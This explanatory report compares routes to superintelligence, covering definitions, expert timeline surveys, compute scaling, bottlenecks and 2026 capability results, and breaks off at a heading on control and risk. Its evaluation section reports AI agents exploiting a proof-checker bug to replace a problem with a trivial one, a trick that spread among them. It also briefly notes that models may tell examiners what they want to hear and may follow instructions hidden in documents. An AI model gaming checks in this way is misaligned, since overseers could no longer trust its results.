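# Routes to superintelligence: which is likeliest, how risky each is, and who would control the result

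## What is superintelligence, and what routes to it have been proposed?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that would far exceed the best human minds, or large human organisations, across almost all cognitive work. Proposed routes to it include training software on data, borrowing the brain's methods, copying a particular brain into a computer, improving living people, and joining many minds into a group that thinks better than its members do. These routes need very different resources. Training software takes enormous data centres, copying a brain takes microscopes fast enough to image all of it, and improving people may mean waiting for a generation of children to grow up. The route that succeeds first will therefore strongly influence who builds superintelligence and who controls it afterwards.

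### What counts as superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the online notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarise in part. Bostrom used the word for any kind of mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, a program that beats the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it is superhuman in only one domain.

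*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that the AI company Google DeepMind published in June 2026 and its researchers have since revised, gives a more demanding definition. It starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can do, and places it at about the level of the median person. A superintelligence has to beat large organisations of experts. It must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The comparison is limited to 2010 technology because people with good enough tools could in principle match a superintelligence by building one and handing it the problem.

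Genewein and colleagues compare a machine with an organisation because one AI may run as millions of instances at once, which makes it hard to say where an individual stops and a group begins. They set the bar high enough that the distinction does not matter. A system that outdid every living expert in their own speciality but could not match what a whole research field achieves in a decade would count as superintelligent under Bostrom's definition but not under DeepMind's. The DeepMind researchers also treat intelligence as a continuum. They rely on the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks. This scale has no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence, and they do not try to draw one.

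The US government now uses a similar term, "Super Intelligence", for artificial intelligence in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the legal meaning of the old one, which covers any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The order also started work on a new definition, but only Congress can change the statute, as the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms side by side on the websites of several departments. The order doesn't change the older meaning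 of "superintelligence", which researchers and AI companies usually write as one word.

### Speed, numbers and quality

*Superintelligence 5*, from the same set of notes, describes Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, each better than a human mind in a different way. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Someone who operated at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time.

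A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. This form does well on work that can be divided, though the minds must spend effort communicating with each other. Ten translators who split up a ten-volume encyclopaedia would finish in about a tenth of the time one would need, whereas ten people looking for the same fact would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom reserved the term for a group that vastly outperforms any existing cognitive system, so today's companies and scientific fields do not qualify.

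Quality superintelligence is harder to picture, since it means doing intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice at any speed. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, illustrated the idea by asking readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the others. For instance, a large enough population of fast thinkers could work out how to design a deeper thinker. He called this their indirect reach and held that it was the same for all of them, even if they are good at different things at first. Vinge's dog example suggests that this holds only if the starting mind is capable of working on the design of a better one.

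### From Good to Bostrom

The argument that machines would overtake people and then move further ahead goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; some catalogues give 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, and argued that designing it would require a better understanding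 of the human brain, human thought, or both.

At a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, an event he called "the Singularity": computers that become superhumanly intelligent on their own; large networks that "wake up" together with their users; computer interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human intellect. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought people were paying too much attention to the first route. Amplifying human intelligence looked easier to him, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans.

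Bostrom (2009), in a short essay titled *Superintelligence*, described much the same routes as Vinge but added the computer simulation of an entire brain, which he treated as the far end of a spectrum of AI methods. His 2014 book of the same title made this a separate route and listed five in all: artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations.

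Both writers found the number of routes reassuring, or alarming, because having several raises the chance that at least one will work. Additional routes raise that chance less when they share an obstacle, though, and Vinge noted that three of his four depended on better computer hardware.

### Training, weights and alignment

Most recent progress in AI has come from machine learning. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The model makes a prediction, such as which word comes next in a passage of text, and the training software measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward the model for solving problems or for giving answers that people prefer. Programmers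 don't write the resulting abilities line by line, and researchers can so far explain only part of what the weights do.

Running a model means using its finished weights to turn a question or task into an output. Training a leading model ties up a large data centre for weeks or months. Running one copy takes a tiny fraction of that hardware, so a developer that has just finished training can use the same machines to run a great many copies. The weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, so thieves and spies want it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model "open-weight", while others keep it on their own servers and sell access.

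A model's compute is the amount of computing power behind it. Better algorithms get the same result with less compute, so analysts often multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If a new method halves the computation a task needs, effective compute doubles even with the same chips.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its designers or society intend. This is difficult because training adjusts a model according to its behaviour. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to say what its examiners like to hear may both give honest answers and score the same in training, but act differently later.

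### The proposed routes

Today's AI companies are on the machine learning route, in which systems learn from data with a great deal of computation. In 2014 there were more candidate approaches to building AI. Writing in The Conversation that year, Bostrom described one that worked from mathematical first principles and another that relied on brute computation, for example by simulating evolution. Genewein and colleagues distinguish four pathways by which AI might progress beyond the human level: greater scale, new algorithms, large groups of AI agents, and AI that does AI research.

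Brain-like AI is also software, but the missing ideas come from neuroscience. Its builders would learn enough about the brain's principles to program them, without reproducing the biological detail or copying a particular person's brain. Some borrowing of this kind has already happened. Bostrom's examples of known principles were that the brain is a neural network, that it learns through reward, and that it handles perception in layers. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that a system built on a handful of such insights might be very unlike a person.

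Whole-brain emulation means copying a brain into a computer model closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would. In the version Bostrom described in The Conversation, technicians freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then traces the neurons and their connections to build a three-dimensional map. The map lacks information about how each type of neuron behaves, so the builders add mathematical models of that behavior and run the result on a large computer. This requires technology to scan the brain, turn the scans into a model and simulate it, but Bostrom thinks it requires no new deep theory. A perfect emulation of an ordinary person would still think like one, so to become superintelligent it would have to be run faster, run in many copies or changed.

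Enhancement begins with living people. Biological methods include drugs for memory and concentration, embryo selection and gene editing; Bostrom's 2009 essay also counts better infant nutrition and less pollution. Brain-computer interfaces try to add machine capacity by connecting directly to the nervous system, and their difficulty depends heavily on how ambitious they are. Vinge thought that a link carrying 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, while tapping the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second but would require an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Enhancement can also lead to superintelligence indirectly, if cleverer people go on to build the machines. Bostrom found this indirect route the most attractive path, even though it might bring machine superintelligence sooner.

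The collective route changes how minds work together without changing the individual minds. Bostrom gave scientific journals, peer review and the patent system as examples of institutions that already raise a society's ability to solve problems. He also cited better communication tools and the inclusion of more of the world's people in productive work. The group could also consist of AI agents, or a mixture of agents and people. In 1993, Vinge regarded the internet as the fastest-moving project of this sort.

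### Questions to put to each route

It is easier to compare such different routes by asking the same questions of each, starting with which input is scarce. It could be chips, electricity, data, a scientific insight, laboratory equipment or time. The answer largely determines how many actors could supply it. If the scarce input is a data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars, only a few frontier developers (companies or state projects able to train AI at or near the most capable level of the day) will be able to compete. If it is an idea that fits in a research paper, many actors could be competing within months of publication.

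How visible a route is matters to everyone except the builder. Neighbours, utilities and foreign governments can notice how much power a very large data centre draws, whereas a change to a training algorithm may be known to only a dozen employees. Visibility does not rule out surprise, because people can watch a project for years and still misjudge when it will pay off. Technology usually improves in small steps, but a participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* suggested that emulation might be an exception. The participant compared it to picking the lock on a store of an advanced civilisation's inventions, where progress yields nothing until the lock opens and all the inventions become available at once.

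Genewein and colleagues list lossless replication among the advantages of digital minds. The owner can duplicate the program together with everything it has learned, stop the copies, and restart them when there is work to do. An enhanced scientist has to be born and educated, and her students have to learn everything from the beginning. Easy copying lets the first holder multiply a capability very quickly, but it also lets anyone who steals the file acquire that capability.

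The routes also differ in how much anyone can know about the resulting mind's motives. According to Bostrom, a sufficiently faithful emulation would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person whose brain was copied. Enhanced people would also start out with human motives, but researchers have to infer a trained model's motives from its behaviour and from what they can understand of its weights. Vinge was not much reassured by human origins. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

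## Which route do researchers expect to arrive first?

Pollsters rarely ask AI researchers which route to superintelligence they expect to arrive first. They ask instead when human-level AI will arrive, or which methods might help to build it. Any ranking of the routes therefore has to combine those answers with other evidence, mainly about how much money and how many people each route has.

### The survey of 2012 and 2013

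In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to "high-level machine intelligence", by which they meant a machine able to do most jobs no worse than an ordinary person would. This is fairly close to asking which route will arrive first. They sent a short online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups and got 170 responses. Respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

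Respondents chose cognitive science most often, at 48%. Artificial neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although today's leading models depend on all three. Whole-brain emulation got 29% overall, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose it, compared with 46% of those from two Oxford conferences on AGI.

Much of that gap comes from who was in each group. The conference-goers already believed that the field should aim directly at general intelligence, and they attended events that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The most cited authors were older than the average academic, and many were known for narrower technical work. Conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and without them emulation's overall share drops from 29% to about 16%.

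The 0% is also less certain than it looks, because only 29 of the 100 authors replied. If eight of the 100 had favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would still have missed all eight about 6% of the time. People who answer questionnaires are also not a random sample.

Respondents also ticked methods they thought would contribute to such a machine, which is different from predicting which route will arrive first. Someone could tick emulation because they believed scanned brains would teach programmers something useful. Some respondents also seem to have treated the list loosely, since 18% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" but only 4% said that there would never be an even chance of such a machine existing. The list also left out enhanced people and human organisations. The survey is decent evidence that enthusiasm for emulation was concentrated in one community, but weak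 evidence about which route will arrive first.

### Newer surveys ask when

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed authors at the main AI conferences since 2016. It asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (the question is reproduced in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*), a far more demanding standard than Müller and Bostrom's. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported that the median date for a 50% chance of this moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, to 2047. In the next round, from December 2024, it was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on results that AI Impacts published only in September 2026. About one in ten of the invited authors replied. Staff at frontier developers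 were probably under-represented, since their employers now publish less at those conferences.

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the dates for the two milestones ought to be close. In the December 2024 round they were 56 years apart, and nobody has fully explained the gap. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They put more trust in the direction of change, which is towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power.

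The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gathers forecasts from AI scientists, industry staff, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a round that defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes by then, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that AGI does not come before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% in roughly the late 2050s.

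The panellists were forecasting whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented a forecast of the panel's future verdict as a forecast of the event itself, and the institute corrected it after readers objected.

| Source | Who answered, and when | What has to exist | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 responses, 2012–13 | A machine that does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
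| Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues | 2,778 AI authors, October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues | The same survey | Full automation possible in every occupation | 2116 |
| Portfolio | 1,580 AI authors, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2042 |
| Portfolio | The same survey | Full automation possible in every occupation | 2098 |
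| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI that beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

Forecasters outside these surveys often give earlier dates. Contributors to the forecasting site Metaculus see an even chance of AGI by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligence could come as soon as 2027.

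The slower forecasts may be too slow. LEAP also asked experts to forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of human expert effort, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already most of the increase the median expert had expected by the end of the year, though one quick jump does not discredit a forecast for 2050.

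As in 2013, it matters who answers. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 were computer scientists, while 97 worked at policy think tanks. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier developers. The staff can see models that outsiders can't, which is a good reason to listen to them, but they may be biased because they work for companies whose value depends on fast progress.

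None of these dates is specific to one route. An emulated brain is also a machine, so it would meet AI Impacts' definition if it did every task better and more cheaply than people. Looking at what people are building is a more useful way to tell the routes apart.

### Money and people

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Survey invitations from AI Impacts give a crude lower bound for AI. The group invited 19,874 people who had published in any of six leading AI venues in a single year, but later discarded nearly a quarter of the replies because the invitations had gone to the wrong people. If the same share of all the invitations were misdirected, about 15,000 AI authors remain, or at least 30 for every person working on emulation. The true ratio must be much higher, because many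 engineers at AI companies never publish.

The gap in funding is even wider. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, while spending specifically on emulation is probably in the tens of millions. Genewein and colleagues estimate that investment in AI computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. At that rate, spending multiplies nearly a hundredfold in five years, so emulation research could grow very quickly for a scientific field and still fall further behind.

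Resources don't guarantee arrival, because a rich field can still be missing an idea it needs and a poor one can get lucky. But emulation would need a lot of luck. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, is about a cubic millimetre.

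Comparable counts of researchers are hard to find for enhancement and the collective route. Many people who work on genetics or brain implants are not thinking about superintelligence. Work on groups of AI agents largely shares a budget with machine learning, since the same companies train the models and run them together.

### Why the routes are not independent

Progress on one route to superintelligence changes how quickly the others advance, so their arrival times are not independent.

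AI helps emulation the most. Zanichelli and colleagues say it has dramatically cut the cost of tracing neurons through the scanned slices. Recent methods have reduced error rates about tenfold, though correcting the remaining errors is still the main cost. A superintelligent AI could presumably do far more, including much of the modelling. So even someone confident that people will one day emulate a human brain might expect superintelligence to come first and bring it about.

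Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that someone will eventually emulate a human brain, and that in nine out of ten of those futures superintelligent AI comes earlier. The chance that emulation comes first is then only 7%. The same well-informed person could therefore give survey answers that differ by a factor of ten, depending on whether the question is if emulation will ever happen or if it will happen first.

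Brain research also influences AI. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 42% of respondents thought that algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience might be among the largest contributors to human-level AI. This makes emulation less likely to come first, since anyone who understood neurons well enough to emulate a brain could probably program some of what they had learned before the scanning was finished, which could produce brain-like AI first.

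Whether enhancement matters depends mainly on how soon the other routes arrive. Children with selected or edited genes could not join AI research for decades, and in most of the forecasts above, AGI arrives at about the same time or sooner. If governments halted large training runs for a generation, the slower routes would have time to matter, so each route's odds of arriving first depend partly on policy.

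### Machine learning first, or today's models first?

People who doubt that current AI will lead to superintelligence usually don't expect another route to arrive first. They can think that machine learning will get there first and also that today's models, which are large networks trained mostly on text and then rewarded for good answers, will never be enough. The missing piece could be a new way of learning from experience, which would still be machine learning.

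Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published on AI or contributed to such work, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system at least as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones outside its training. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% thought that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% thought that they are enough.

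Yet 66% of the same researchers said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. Both views drew majorities, so at least 19 of the 103 researchers must believe that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough and also that it is here or nearly here. Some may expect the breakthrough soon. Others may expect AI to help find it, in which case today's models would not have to become superintelligent themselves. With a sample this small, the percentages could easily be off by ten points, even if the respondents were typical of the field.

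Respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which the poll defined as far surpassing the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Only 5.9% said it exists, 20.6% placed it six to ten years away, and 12.7% more than 25 years away.

Whether current methods are enough also affects who builds superintelligence first. If they aren't, a smaller group might find the missing idea, though it would probably still want a large data centre to use it. The idea might also come from outside mainstream machine learning. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects it to come from the brain's learning algorithms.

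Predictions about the next few years don't settle which route will arrive first. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* argues that the main drivers of recent progress, including more computing power and more researchers, should last until at least 2028. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will continue without a major obstacle until the end of the decade, but also that the current approach will reach its limits by then. The second International AI Safety Report, on which more than 100 experts worked, says that progress up to 2030 could level off, slow down, hold steady or accelerate dramatically, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026).

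### A ranking

Machine learning will very probably arrive first. It has most of the money and people, its systems already do a good deal of professional intellectual work, and advances on related routes tend to help it progress. Groups of AI agents should rank next to it, because the same developers would run many copies of the same models.

Brain-like AI is the next most likely to arrive first. Far fewer people work on it than on mainstream machine learning, but it depends more on an insight than on a large industry, and a good enough insight could spread quickly through existing data centres. Emulation is much less likely to arrive first, though it has a much better chance of happening eventually. Enhancement will probably produce modest benefits before anyone emulates a human brain, but it ranks below emulation as a direct route to superintelligence because a working emulation, unlike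 a person, could be copied and sped up. Groups made up only of people come last, at least under DeepMind's more demanding definition.

The main uncertainty is how far current methods will go. If they stall around 2030, the expected dates move back by an amount nobody can estimate well, and brain-like AI has more time to catch up. The stall would probably have to last for decades for emulation or enhancement to come first, despite AI systems and many thousands of researchers looking for a way around it.

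## How could machine learning produce superintelligence?

Machine learning could produce superintelligence if developers keep making their systems larger, find better methods, or do both. Genewein and colleagues describe these as two of four pathways; the others are groups of AI agents and recursive improvement. All four can advance at once, and progress on one tends to help the others. Of the four, only scaling has a long enough record to extrapolate from.

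### How fast effective compute grows

Growth in effective compute is the product of three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. Without the better algorithms, the product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest training runs.

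If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows 100,000-fold in five years. This total depends heavily on the growth rate of each trend, because any difference compounds. For instance, the threefold figure for algorithms comes largely from older image-recognition programs, and a newer estimate for modern models is sixfold.

| What continues | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
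| All three trends | 11.25-fold | about 180,000-fold |
| All three, with algorithms improving sixfold | 22.5-fold | about 5.8 million-fold |
| Chips and algorithms, with flat spending | 4.5-fold | about 1,800-fold |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | about 8-fold |

The flat-spending case matters because spending is the trend that is hardest to sustain. If companies start at $500 billion a year and increase spending 2.5-fold each year, they would be spending about $49 trillion a year after five years, well over a third of current world output. AI would have to enlarge the economy enormously before anyone could pay that.

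Progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, but 1,800-fold is probably optimistic. Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly if the supply of hardware grew more slowly.

In the June version of the DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues imagined that the world's computers could at first run only 1,000 copies of an AGI. With tenfold growth each year, they could run 100 million copies five years later. With flat spending, they could run about 1.8 million, which is still more than the number of scientists and engineers in most countries.

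The same arithmetic makes existing abilities cheaper. If the cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today will cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to turn much intellectual work into a commodity even if the best models stop improving. Costs have recently fallen quickly. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

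### Why more compute need not mean proportionally more intelligence

The case for scaling rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink fairly smoothly as compute, data and model size grow together. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining error. If that fraction were 10%, a 100,000-fold increase would still leave 59% of the original error, and halving the error would take almost 4 million times the compute.

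Prediction error isn't the same as ability, though. A slightly lower error rate might let a model finish a proof that it would otherwise get wrong halfway through. Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in compute will bring steady gains in ability, exponential gains or something in between.

Much of intelligence can be viewed as search. Planning searches through possible futures, and learning searches through possible explanations. More compute allows more search, but the number of possibilities often grows exponentially as the search goes deeper. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need 100,000 times as much compute to look about three moves further ahead. The best chess programs win because they are good at choosing which lines to examine. That skill comes from better methods and from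 learning, but the assumptions behind it can later limit how good the program gets.

Developers can also let a model use more computation when it answers, for example by writing out several lines of reasoning and picking the best. This helps a good deal, but Genewein and colleagues note that the gains level off fairly quickly in today's models.

The gap between the United States and China gives a rough idea of how much extra compute improves capability. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts the American advantage in compute at around tenfold and the resulting lead in capability at about seven months. That lead is valuable but shorter than the year or so that effective compute takes to grow tenfold, perhaps partly because Chinese developers can learn from American methods and models.

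### New paradigms

The later, reward-based stages of training have begun to use more computation than the original prediction stage. Today's developers freeze a model's weights once training ends. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe is not enough for AGI. Current models are still weak at retaining what they learn from experience after training, working with very long material, and planning reliably.

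Adding these abilities to today's networks would extend the current paradigm, and a very large research community is working on it. A paradigm shift would replace the network's design or the way it learns. One candidate is a network that runs on specialised chips and whose units communicate in brief pulses, as neurons do. Another is a system trained with rewards from the start. Developers would probably pursue such ideas seriously only once the current approach stopped improving, and nobody can forecast what the ideas would achieve.

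A good new method might be hard to recognise, because its advantage may appear only at large scale. Reaching that scale takes money and engineering, and the available chips and software may suit the old method better. This helps developers with large data centres, even when the idea comes from someone else.

Better methods have already produced large gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% between January and October 2025. Developers achieved this largely without bigger training runs, by using rewards to train models to reason. Bengio and colleagues took this as a sign that more such techniques remain to be found.

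A theoretical argument also suggests that the current paradigm could go a long way. It starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every explanation of its observations that a computer could in principle run, gives simpler explanations more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI itself, but training a network to predict a huge variety of data roughly approximates AIXI's prediction, and planning software could supply the rest. No known theorem rules out reaching superintelligence this way, but the argument doesn't establish how much compute a good enough approximation would need, and it could be more than anyone will ever have.

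### What could slow progress down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks and suggest what might overcome each one. They leave open how severe each bottleneck is.

High-quality human text may run out later this decade, since developers' demand for it is growing faster than people write it. Repeatedly training models on their own raw output tends to make them worse, but developers can improve the output first, for instance by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping only the answers that pass a check. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from games against itself. These methods work best where a computer can check the result, so good data will probably stay scarcer in politics or management than in mathematics.

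Chips, power stations and money are harder to obtain. Memory chips are already in short supply, and the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary makes them, expects demand to exceed supply by about 20% through 2030, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*. Even with enough chips, large systems can spend much of their time moving data between them. However, AI revenue can pay for more hardware, and better algorithms reduce the amount each task needs.

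There may be a limit to how capable current machine learning methods can make models. Models still state falsehoods confidently and can still fall for instructions hidden in a document. Both problems have eased over successive generations, so adding to the current methods may be enough to solve them. But if the problems come from training on a fixed collection of data, developers may need a different kind of learning.

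Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI could help supply the extra researchers. With effective compute growing 4.5-fold a year, a flat budget would run 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher after about two years. The copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish and factories to be built.

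A more speculative worry is that AI trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. No person of that time could have done so either without the observations and mathematics of the next two centuries, so the example is weaker evidence for the barrier than it seems. Learning directly from sensors and experiments might overcome the barrier, but the speed of physical processes would then limit progress. Large groups of human-level systems might achieve a great deal without overcoming it.

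Evaluation seems to be one of the most serious of the seven. Training needs a score, and strong systems find ways to raise it without doing the work. In one case study, AI agents were trying to prove hard conjectures when one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents reported it and staged a boycott. Once AI is well beyond human ability, experts may be unable to tell a good answer from a merely plausible one.

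AI could help write the tests. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) used small models to certify test items that might measure stronger ones. The most successful, Qwen3-14B, certified 51 of 107 valid items. The test could rate stronger models only within a limited, sparsely covered range, but that range may extend to models far more capable than the certifying model.

Governments or developers could also slow progress on purpose. New York's governor has ordered a one-year halt to new data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 1* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,290 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that Anthropic's chief executive,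 Dario Amodei, has since set out steps the company is taking on its own. Commercial and military competition discourages slowing down, and a builder refused in New York can try another state. A significant, lasting slowdown would probably need agreement between the United States and China.

### The record in late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat what people have already worked out. But it doesn't settle the question of the abstraction barrier, because people had posed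 the problem and built the mathematics around it.

AI can also sustain long projects. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days and produced a system that boots on a laptop, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

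Ordinary paid work has proved harder. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, from start to finish. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, which means the best model still failed about five projects in six.

Broader measures also suggest fast progress. Clark presents the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 40 benchmarks, in a talk arguing that AI is likely to improve much faster than people expect. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence from the International AI Safety Report that performance on many benchmarks has improved faster in recent years. Models now score close to the maximum on many of these benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

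Anthropic's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says that Fable 5.2 controls robots much better than earlier Claude models, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-arm robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Hindustan Times reports. GPT-6.2 Astra is more uneven. Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants.

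The main evidence on the other side concerns reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text.

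These figures overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. But even small error rates matter in long tasks. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right and cannot notice its mistakes, it will complete 100 steps without an error only about 5% of the time.

Automatic checking probably explains much of the contrast. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid step, and a broken operating system fails to boot, so a model can make many mistakes and still succeed. A client's animation has no such checker. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called the model "almost" AGI but said it still falls well behind people in some areas. Machine learning has come close enough to general human ability that superintelligence by this route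 is a serious prospect, but it may arrive in mathematics and software years before it arrives in work where nobody can check the answer quickly.

### What this route means for control and risk

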